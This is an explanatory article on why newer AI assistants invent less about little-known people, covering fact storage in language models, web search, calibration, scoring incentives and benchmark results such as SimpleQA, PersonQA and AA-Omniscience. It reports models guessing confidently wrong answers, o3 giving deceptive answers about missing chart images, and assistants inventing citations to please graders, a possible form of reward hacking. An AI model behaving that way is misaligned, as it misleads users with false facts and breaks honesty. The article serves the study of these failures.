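# Why newer AI assistants invent less about people they do not know: calibration, caution and web search

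## What an assistant can do when asked about someone it does not know

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Early assistants, when asked about somebody little known, often replied with a fluent biography containing invented dates and jobs. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Newer assistants hallucinate less about such people. More often, they reply that they have no information about the person, or they search the web before answering. Several different changes could produce that improvement, and they look much the same to the user.

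In his February 2025 lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asked two systems about Orson Kovacs, a name he had made up. Falcon 7B, an open model already a few years old, answered that Kovacs was an American science fiction writer. Karpathy asked it twice more and got a character from a 1950s TV show, then a former minor league baseball player. ChatGPT searched the web and suggested that the name combined the names of two real entertainers, Orson Bean and Ernie Kovacs, adding a doubtful story about projects they had shared. When Karpathy repeated the question and told ChatGPT to use no tools, it replied that no well-known public figure had that name and that he might be thinking of Ernie Kovacs.

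Asking about an invented name can't show whether a model recognizes the gaps in its knowledge or has become cautious about every unfamiliar name, because declining is always the right response. Karpathy commented that the model "knows that it doesn't know", and he may be right, but a model that was only more cautious would have given the same reply. It would also have declined questions about real people whom it could have described correctly.

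Declining to answer can be a mistake when the person is real. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of Adam Kalai, who worked on the research. A widely used chatbot gave three different titles for his PhD dissertation and three different birthdays, all wrong. Both questions had a right answer, which a model with better recall might have given.

### How a model stores facts, and why it stores rare ones badly

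A language model is trained to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (millions or billions of numbers) to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Whatever the model retains about a person is a by-product of these adjustments, not an entry in a table of facts. Thousands of pages about someone lead to thousands of small adjustments, while a single staff page leads to very few.

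The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) states that the expected adjustment for a fact is proportional to how often it appears in the training text. For a rare fact, the model can often do better on average by predicting a common continuation than the true one. For example, a big city is a decent guess for an unknown chemist's birthplace.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this in small models trained on biographies of made-up people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The models first learned which values were common. Their progress then stalled at the level a model could reach without knowing anything about any individual. The length of the stall was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. The models began to link attributes to names only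 after the stall ended.

As soon as they had learned anything about individuals, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. This is less surprising given how the network processes names. Early layers combine the parts of a name into one internal pattern, which later layers use roughly as a lookup key. The network computes an output whether or not the key is familiar.

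In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested how often a fact must appear in training text for a model to learn it. They mixed biographies of 20,000 synthetic people into ordinary web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement in recall came between about 10 and 100 appearances. It had around 40 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a commercial assistant's, so the specific threshold does not carry over to larger systems.

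Size does matter a good deal. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked the results against bibliographic databases. Across 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the quality of recall with

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation. On this account a bigger model can partly make up for thin coverage. The test concerned references and not people, but Smith and colleagues cite earlier work with the same pattern for named entities: accuracy rises with the number of training documents that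 mention them.

However, the largest models in particular can store a fact without being able to produce it on request. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately. They counted a Wikipedia fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article's text up to that point, and as recalled if the model also answered four plain questions about it, two in each direction. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting the model reason before it answered raised recall of the rare facts by 20.1 percentage points.

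So a model sometimes appears not to know a fact that it has stored but failed to recall. But "rare" in this test means having a little-read Wikipedia page, and most obscure people have no page at all. For them, the older explanation that the model never stored the fact is probably right much of the time.

### What a search tool changes

Developers teach a model to search by training it on example conversations, from which it learns to emit a special marker followed by a query. This request is known as a tool call. When the software running the model detects the marker, it pauses the text generation, sends the query to a search engine and pastes the results into the context window, the text the model reads when it predicts the next word. Karpathy's lecture compares the facts in the parameters to a vague memory of something read a month ago, and the context window to working memory. A search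 adds text about the person to the context window but does not change the parameters.

Web search only helps if it finds the right page. No page about Orson Kovacs existed, so the search returned pages about people with similar names, and ChatGPT's answer was arguably worse with search than without it.

The model also has to decide whether to search. When Karpathy asked how many Stanley Cups the hockey goaltender Dominik Hašek had won, ChatGPT answered correctly from memory and ran no search. If a model searches only for people it can't answer about from memory, it must already have some ability to tell them from the people it can. But a product could also search on every question about a person, and its low rate of invention would then come from the search engine rather than from that ability. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*,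 make this point about current tests of search tools, which mostly grade the final answer and ignore whether the model had any reason to search.

### The possible responses

An assistant that has to say who somebody is can:

- give a correct answer
- give a wrong answer
- admit that it does not know
- refuse on privacy grounds
- search, and then do any of these.

A grader that checks only whether the model gave a specific answer will count a privacy refusal as an admission of ignorance, although the model may be able to recall the facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that family of models, lists personal data among the categories of disallowed content that the company tests. OpenAI also filters training text to reduce the personal information in it, which should leave a model with less to recall about private individuals. Concern for privacy can therefore change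 replies both through refusals and through what the model can recall.

Hedged answers, such as "I think she taught chemistry, but I'm not sure", are also awkward to grade. If the guess is false, a grader that checks only the guess will mark the answer wrong, but Yona and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination as long as the stated doubt matched the model's real uncertainty.

### Four causes that look alike

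A model can invent fewer answers in four ways. It may know more, so that it answers correctly where an older model guessed. It may be more selective, declining the questions it would get wrong while still answering those it would get right. It may be more cautious, declining more readily whether or not it knows the answer. It may also search the web.

Yona and colleagues argue that models without tools have improved on factual questions mostly by gaining knowledge, and have improved much less at recognising the limits of that knowledge.

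In the strict sense, a model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results: of the answers it gives with 60% confidence, 60% should be right. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could attach 60% confidence to every answer, be right 60% of the time, and so be perfectly calibrated. Its confidence would be useless for deciding which questions to decline. People often say that newer models are "better calibrated", but this is an imprecise description of the change.

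The relevant measure for that decision is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often report it as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with 25% wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the wrong answers down to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its right ones. At 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work, it still had to discard about 28%. The one result they cite for biographies, on GPT-4o-mini, is between 0.68 and 0.72. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

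Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, gives selectivity and caution a number each. Let H be the share of would-be wrong answers that the model declines, and F the share of would-be right answers that it declines along with them. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means better selectivity. A lower c means more caution.

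A model that declines 80% of the questions it would get wrong and 20% of those it would get right has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. If it becomes more cautious while its selectivity stays the same, then by the time it declines 95% of the questions it would get wrong, it will also decline about 48% of those it would get right. A more selective model, with a d′ of 2.49, could reach the same 95% while declining only 20% of the questions it would get right. A test that used only names neither model knew would show no difference between these two models.

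Both quantities vary among real models. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applied these formulas to AI agents that had to choose between carrying out a task and holding back, and found values of d′ from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models from different companies differed most clearly in c, the threshold for acting. These results concern decisions about actions, and a model may behave differently when asked about people.

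*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) argues that, for factual questions, the standard calibration score mixes sensitivity (here, selectivity) with bias (here, caution). The argument is sound, but its example supports it only weakly. In a test of three small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the better calibration score, while Mistral-7B-Instruct scored higher on a measure related to d′. Cacioli concludes that Mistral is better at separating right from wrong and is merely less cautious. But Llama had the higher AUROC in the same experiment, 0.773 to 0.713, and Cacioli warns that the Mistral estimate is unstable.

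### Counting the answers

Three rates recur in the evidence. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers incorrectly. The guessing rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it measures how often a model that lacks the answer gives one anyway.

OpenAI published a comparison of o4-mini and its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, that shows why the difference matters. Both are small models that reason before they answer. Without web access, the models answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each.

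| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% |
| Guessing rate | 26 / (26 + 52) = 33% | 75 / (75 + 1) = 99% |

The older model gave slightly more right answers than the newer one, but nearly three times as many wrong ones. Most tests count only right answers, so its habit of guessing raises its score.

Neither model could search, and accuracy fell slightly, so neither search nor more knowledge can explain the gap. That leaves caution and selectivity. Caution rose, since the share of questions declined went from 1% to 52%. Selectivity also played a part. If o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. Unless its knowledge was far greater than o4-mini's, it must have declined mostly questions it would have got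 wrong.

This doesn't show that the newer model is better at picking out its own likely errors. o4-mini might have done so just as well if its training had led it to decline more often, but it declined only 1% of the questions, which is too few to judge by. The extra caution appears to have lowered accuracy by two points, but the loss could be larger, because the newer model might have scored above 24% if it had answered everything.

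The guessing rate can also mislead, because a model that declines every question gets a perfect score of zero. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) noted in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 difficult questions without tools, that such a model would have come fourth of 36 on their overall index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the third-lowest guessing rate is 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. A small model can get a low rate by declining nearly everything it does not know, which may be most of the test.

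Published "hallucination rates" can be hard to compare because the term covers several different fractions. In OpenAI's SimpleQA tables it means the error rate, while Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind AA-Omniscience, uses it for the guessing rate. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's hallucination rate was 75% by OpenAI's definition and 99% by Artificial Analysis's. The error rate equals the guessing rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right. Jackson and colleagues reported a guessing rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, with 39% accuracy, so its error rate was about 49%. For Claude 4.5 Haiku they reported a guessing rate of 26%, with 16% accuracy, so its error rate was about 22%.

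Even a single document can contain several figures, each with a different denominator, that could be quoted as the fall in hallucinations. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compares gpt-5-main with the older GPT-4o. On ChatGPT traffic with browsing switched on, the share of factual claims with an error fell by 26%, and the share of responses with at least one major error fell by 44%. On SimpleQA without the web, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 52% to 47%, a drop of about a tenth.

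The DeepLearning.AI news item *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* also gets this wrong. It describes the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, the two figures would add up to 142% of the questions. With the denominator that Artificial Analysis uses, the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

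## Theory: why models guess, and when declining pays

On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 99% of the questions and got three quarters of them wrong. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proposed an explanation for such guessing in the paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025). They argue that learning to imitate text makes a model produce some false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. Later training could remove the habit, but developers compare models mainly by accuracy, which rewards guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds experiments.

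### Why true training text still leads to false statements

The argument starts with base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with a seemingly easier task, sorting them into valid and false ones. In their hypothetical test, half the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and half are false and picked at random. "I don't know" counts as valid. A base model can be used for sorting because it assigns every statement a probability. It labels a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and otherwise labels it false.

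The theorem is that, for any base model,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of false statements in what the model writes, and err with the subscript iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the sorting test that it gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, so |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration that compares the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with how often those statements occur in real text.

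A model that accepts a false statement must also write it fairly often, because accepting it means giving it a probability above 1/|E|. Rejecting valid statements also leads a model to write false ones. Suppose the valid statements that a model rejects make up 30% of real text. If δ is zero, the model also gives 30% of its own probability to statements it rejects. Little of that 30% can go to valid statements, so most of it goes to false ones.

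Suppose a base model has to give the birthdays of 1,000 people, after training on text that always states a date. It has memorised 500 of the birthdays. The other 500 people never appeared in the text, so for each of them it gives every day of the year a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects all of these people's true birthdays, which make up a quarter of the sorting test. Each person has two valid replies (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, and δ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.25 − 2/364, or 49.5%. The actual rate is 49.9%, since a random date is right once in 365 tries.

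The same model could avoid every error by replying "I don't know" about the 500 strangers. It would then put half its probability on a reply that never appears in the training text, so δ would rise to 0.5 and the inequality would still hold. Ordinary training on text works against this because it tends to shrink δ. Whenever δ is not zero, the model can predict the text better by scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down.

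"Calibrated" therefore has an unusual meaning here, describing how closely a model's output matches the statistics of its training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Such an assistant could still be excellent at predicting which of its answers are likely to be right.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the theory ties the error rate to the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times. Albert Einstein's appears five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two local chemists once each. The once-seen share is 2/10, or 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new. A base model that imitates the text will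 therefore give birthdays for people it has never read about roughly 20% of the time, and nearly all of those will be wrong.

The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where s is the once-seen share, N is the number of training statements and |E| is now the smallest number of false answers to any question. The usual summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million statements and δ at zero, the formula gives 18.0%. With one million it gives only 7.7%, and with ten thousand it gives nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can come close to the limit, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the 100-million case.

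The bound uses facts that appear once in the training text as a stand-in for facts that never appear. It allows for a model that memorises a birthday it saw once, but real models do worse. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, a small model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. The bound also applies to questions in the same mix as the training text, so a test made up entirely of obscure people should produce far more errors.

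Country capitals appear many times, so the bound for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Most scholarly publications also appear in several places, such as publishers' sites and CVs, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues say this is because neural networks are a poor way to store a list of titles. That is plausible, but it means the once-seen share explains only some hallucinations.

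Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's bound. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed well below the once-seen share because miscalibration also rose. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study.

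Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated a small language model, T5-small, by repeating 5% of its training biographies ten times late in training. Hallucination fell by about 40% with little change in accuracy. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, though early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The experiment confirms that false statements can become rarer without any gain in knowledge. But the 40% applies to text that the model wrote freely, where it could drift towards people it had learned well, which an assistant can't do when asked about a particular obscure person.

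### How scoring rewards a guess

Further training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but whether declining improves its score depends on how answers are graded. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A model with a chance p of being right earns p points on average by answering and nothing by declining, so declining never scores higher, however small p is. OpenAI gives the example of guessing a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses would score about 10 points more than one that always declines, but would give about 3,640 wrong dates.

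Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the test's designer sets L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 version of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, which is a slip.)

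With scores of +1, 0 and −1, a model therefore does best by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The AA-Omniscience index and the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 both use this scoring. Even a perfectly calibrated model that maximises such a score will give wrong answers. Suppose a model faces five groups of 100 questions, and knows exactly that its chance of answering a question correctly is 90% in the first group, 70% in the second, 60% in the third, 30% in the fourth and 5% in the fifth.

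| Score for a wrong answer | Answers above | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 255 | 245 | 0 | 49% |
| −1 | 50% | 220 | 80 | 200 | 16% |
| −3 | 75% | 90 | 10 | 400 | 2% |

The model's knowledge and its ability to judge its own answers are the same in every row. Only its caution changes, and the error rate falls from 49% to 2%.

Biographies are harder than single questions. Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood. If a biography has ten details, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it has only about a 60% chance of containing no errors. With a penalty of 3, the model should not write it, although it could safely give any one of the details. It could write a shorter biography instead.

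### Do developers follow the score?

The link between scoring rules and how actual models behave is the least certain part of the theory. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations. The theory is that they contribute indirectly, because developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their results on benchmarks (standard tests), and so favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may still score below a fair answer with some made-up facts.

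*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another, more direct cause of invention. In many training methods, a second model grades the answers, and such graders tend to give higher scores to long, fluent answers and to miss small factual errors. Training for those scores would encourage detailed inventions even if developers ignored leaderboards.

For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring could discourage a developer from adopting a fix meant to reduce errors. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. With the fix, each model answered twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, which would count against it on an accuracy leaderboard. But its net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which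 implies that its error rate fell from about 44% to about 14%. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained on the net score.

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. When the rule was equivalent to losing one point for a wrong answer, all four models got better net scores even without the fix. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22, so some of its earlier errors must have been guesses it could have withheld. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still answered too often without the fix, even with the rule stated. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

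Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, again without search, and their result is the most useful one for explaining the change between generations. They tested both models first with the plain question and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only right answers would count.

| | GPT-5-mini, plain | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, plain | o4-mini, told to guess |
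|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

When both models had to guess, they did almost equally well, which confirms that the newer model made fewer errors almost entirely because it often declined to answer. One added instruction was enough to switch off this behavior and bring back almost all of the wrong answers.

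These figures also give a rough estimate of how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline. If its guesses show what it would have answered if it had not declined, it declined about 73% of the questions it would have got wrong and about 27% of those it would have got right. It was therefore clearly selective, with a d′ of about 1.2 and a c close to 0 in signal detection terms. Comparing its selectivity with o4-mini's would require running o4-mini with a stated penalty.

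### What each cause should look like

On this theory, a model that knows more is more likely to be right, so its error rate falls under any scoring rule. If it is trained for accuracy alone, it will still guess at everything it has not learned, so its guessing rate should stay near 100%. Changing the scoring to favor declining should make the model decline more questions without changing what it knows, so accuracy should stay level or fall a little.

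Better selectivity can reduce errors with no change in knowledge or scoring. In the 500-question example, the model would get 51% of the questions right if it answered them all. If it gave every answer 51% confidence, it would be calibrated but have no selectivity. With a penalty of 1, it would answer every question and get 245 wrong, compared with 80 for the model whose confidence matched its chance of being right on each question.

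When a search finds something, it raises the model's chance of being right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about obscure people and has a 5% chance of getting each one right from memory. Search finds a good page for 60 of the questions, which raises the chance on those to 95%, and finds nothing for the other 40.

| | Only right answers count | Wrong answers cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 5 right, 95 wrong | 100 declined |
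| Search | 59 right, 41 wrong | 57 right, 3 wrong, 40 declined |

After the 40 failed searches, the model has the same incentive to guess as before. According to OpenAI's paper, the proof that declining never scores better than guessing under accuracy scoring applies equally to models that can search. Changing the score without adding search removes all the errors in this example, but the user learns nothing about anyone. If the model had learned about the same 60 people in training, its answers would look the same as those in the search row. A tester has to switch search off to tell whether the answers came from search or training.

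The theory also implies that declining well can be easier for a model with less knowledge. OpenAI's example is a question in Māori. A model with no Māori can decline to answer, while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Objections

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the theory outright. They attribute hallucination to the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. They argue that a transformer must always produce a next word, and that it represents how words go together but has no record of what it knows. They conclude that it cannot tell when to decline, so rewarding it for declining cannot solve the problem. They propose an outside checker that compares each claim with a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. They report that the checker prevented all false answers in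 their tests.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Kalai and colleagues, who also trace the origin of hallucination to learning from text. Their theorem does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction, and they say hallucination survives later training because of how models are scored. A model that must produce a next word can still decline to answer, because it can produce the words "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce such phrases, but they say it would have no internal basis for deciding when to use them.

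The evidence is against that last claim. If GPT-5-mini had no such basis, it should have declined about the same share of the questions it would get right as of those it would get wrong. It declined roughly 27% of the former and 73% of the latter. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of ten open models just before they began to reply, and measured how strongly each leaned towards answering. This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked necessary text, so the result may not fully apply to questions about obscure people.

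Few people dispute that checking works, and the outside checker's success doesn't show that changing the rewards fails. And a database can confirm only the facts it contains, so for most obscure people it would block true answers as well as false ones.

OpenAI's paper disputes the claim that hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, arguing that one could easily build a model that never hallucinates. The model would answer a fixed list of questions with known answers and say "I don't know" to everything else. This is correct, but nobody wants such an assistant. The paper also cites proofs that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or miss some valid ones. Declining lets a model avoid errors, but it also leaves unanswered some questions the model would have gotten right.

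Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely say how confident they want an assistant to be before it answers. So a model that adjusts well to a stated penalty may still pick the wrong threshold in an ordinary conversation.

### What the theory can't settle

The theory explains why models might guess and what could make them stop, but not what made newer models decline more. The improvement even fits the theory slightly awkwardly. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in mid-2025 still rewarded guessing, yet GPT-5-mini, released that summer, declined most SimpleQA questions. Developers must have been aiming at something besides those scores. OpenAI's published rules for its models do rank a wrong answer below no answer, but they aren't evidence of how the company trained any particular model.

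In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them by experiment. He tried to separate them using 900 questions and twelve versions of open models, taken before and after training as assistants. That training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources also sharply increased invention in the trained assistants, but not in the three base models.

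This fits the idea that models learn to produce whatever looks good to a grader. However, Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be largest where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, and it was not. He accepts that the assistants may have been following the instruction to give sources. He writes that proving that rewards cause invention would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

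*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) also asks whether a change in results under new incentives means that the model has become more capable or only that it has moved its threshold for answering. It suggests keeping the questions fixed and varying only the wording of the incentive. The comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini comes close to that design, and most of the difference between them was in willingness to answer. But the comparison covers one pair of small models from one company, on general trivia and without search.

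## Tests without search: how newer models compare with older ones

Without search, a newer model can make fewer errors only by answering more questions correctly or by guessing less often when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini, almost entirely because it guessed less. That comparison covers only one pair of small models. In most other comparisons, the newer model knows more than the older one, but some newer models also guess more.

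### PersonQA: more right answers and more wrong ones

PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions about people, with publicly available facts as answers. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini compares those models on PersonQA with o1, an older reasoning model.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Declined (implied) | 37% | 8% | 16% |
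| Guessing rate (implied) | 30% | 80% | 75% |

The first two rows are OpenAI's figures. The other two follow from them if "hallucination rate" means wrong answers as a share of all questions, as it does in OpenAI's SimpleQA tables. If it means wrong answers as a share of attempted answers, the error rates would be about 29% for o3 and 9% for o1. If it means the guessing rate, they would be about 14% for o3 and 8% for o1. On all three readings, o3 made more errors than o1, the model it replaced. The models probably had no web access, since a web search would have turned up many of the public facts they got wrong.

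Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 12 more correctly than o1 and 17 more incorrectly, and it declined to answer 29 fewer. o3 was clearly better on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o1 would have scored 31 and o3 26.

o3's higher accuracy may not mean that it had learned more about people than o1. o1 declined more than a third of the questions. If OpenAI had instructed it to guess instead, it might have got enough of them right to come close to o3's accuracy.

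### SimpleQA: small models learned to decline, and large ones barely did

Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reported SimpleQA results for seven models without web access. The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures. The other two are calculated from them, and rounding could change the share declined by a percentage point.

| | Accuracy | Error rate | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
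| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |

gpt-5-thinking replaced o3, and its error rate was six points lower. One of those points came from better accuracy and five from declining. gpt-5-main improved on GPT-4o by five points, two from accuracy and three from declining. Both new models still guessed at nearly nine out of ten questions that they could not answer correctly. The dramatic change in the mini model therefore does not describe the whole GPT-5 generation.

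One possible reason is that a small model can decline often and lose few correct answers, because most of the answers it would give are wrong. A large model would lose more, because its doubtful answers are right more often. OpenAI could have trained all of these models towards the same goal and still ended up with different rates of declining, although nothing in the table shows that it did.

Declining also doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge. gpt-5-thinking-nano declined more questions than the mini model and had almost the same guessing rate, but it answered half as many questions correctly and made more errors.

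### Long answers improved much more than short ones

OpenAI also tested the reasoning models on longer answers, with browsing on and off. The prompts came from LongFact, which asks for detailed responses about objects or concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each response and then check them with a browsing tool. With browsing off, gpt-5-thinking still made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3.

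On SimpleQA, with the same two models and no web access, the error rate fell only from 46% to 40%. In a longer answer such as a biography, a model can leave out a birthday it isn't sure of and still write something useful, but a question that asks only for the birthday forces it to answer or decline. The biographies were also of notable people, and a model can usually find something safe to say about them. A user who asks for a short account of a well-known person may therefore have noticed a much bigger improvement than the one measured on SimpleQA.

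The same card has two tests in which the right response is to point out that something is missing or wrong. In one, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9% of the time. The other, AbstentionBench, is a collection of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. o3 correctly declined 44% of these and gpt-5-thinking 53%. The newer model was much better at admitting that an image was missing, but it seems to have improved less where the problem is harder to spot. A gap in the model's memory is probably hard to spot too, because nothing in the question reveals it.

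### How AA-Omniscience works

OpenAI's tests mostly cover its own models. Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and has since used it to test models from many companies. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. None of these groups is specifically about people, so the results are better evidence of how models handle gaps in their knowledge in general than of how they handle biographies.

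Jackson and colleagues used an AI agent to write the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation. The agent then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one source. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several leading companies to make sure the set was hard enough. If some questions stayed in the set partly because the models of 2025 got them wrong, later models may look slightly better by comparison.

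The models have no tools. Before each question, an instruction tells them to answer only if they are confident and adds that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, where the answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is wrong. The overall score is

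$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

so it runs from −100 to 100, and partial answers and declining count for nothing either way.

The guessing rates on AA-Omniscience are high, but they would probably be even higher in ordinary conversation. Users rarely tell an assistant that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one, as the test's instruction does, and Kalai and colleagues showed that a single sentence about scoring can change how often a model declines to answer.

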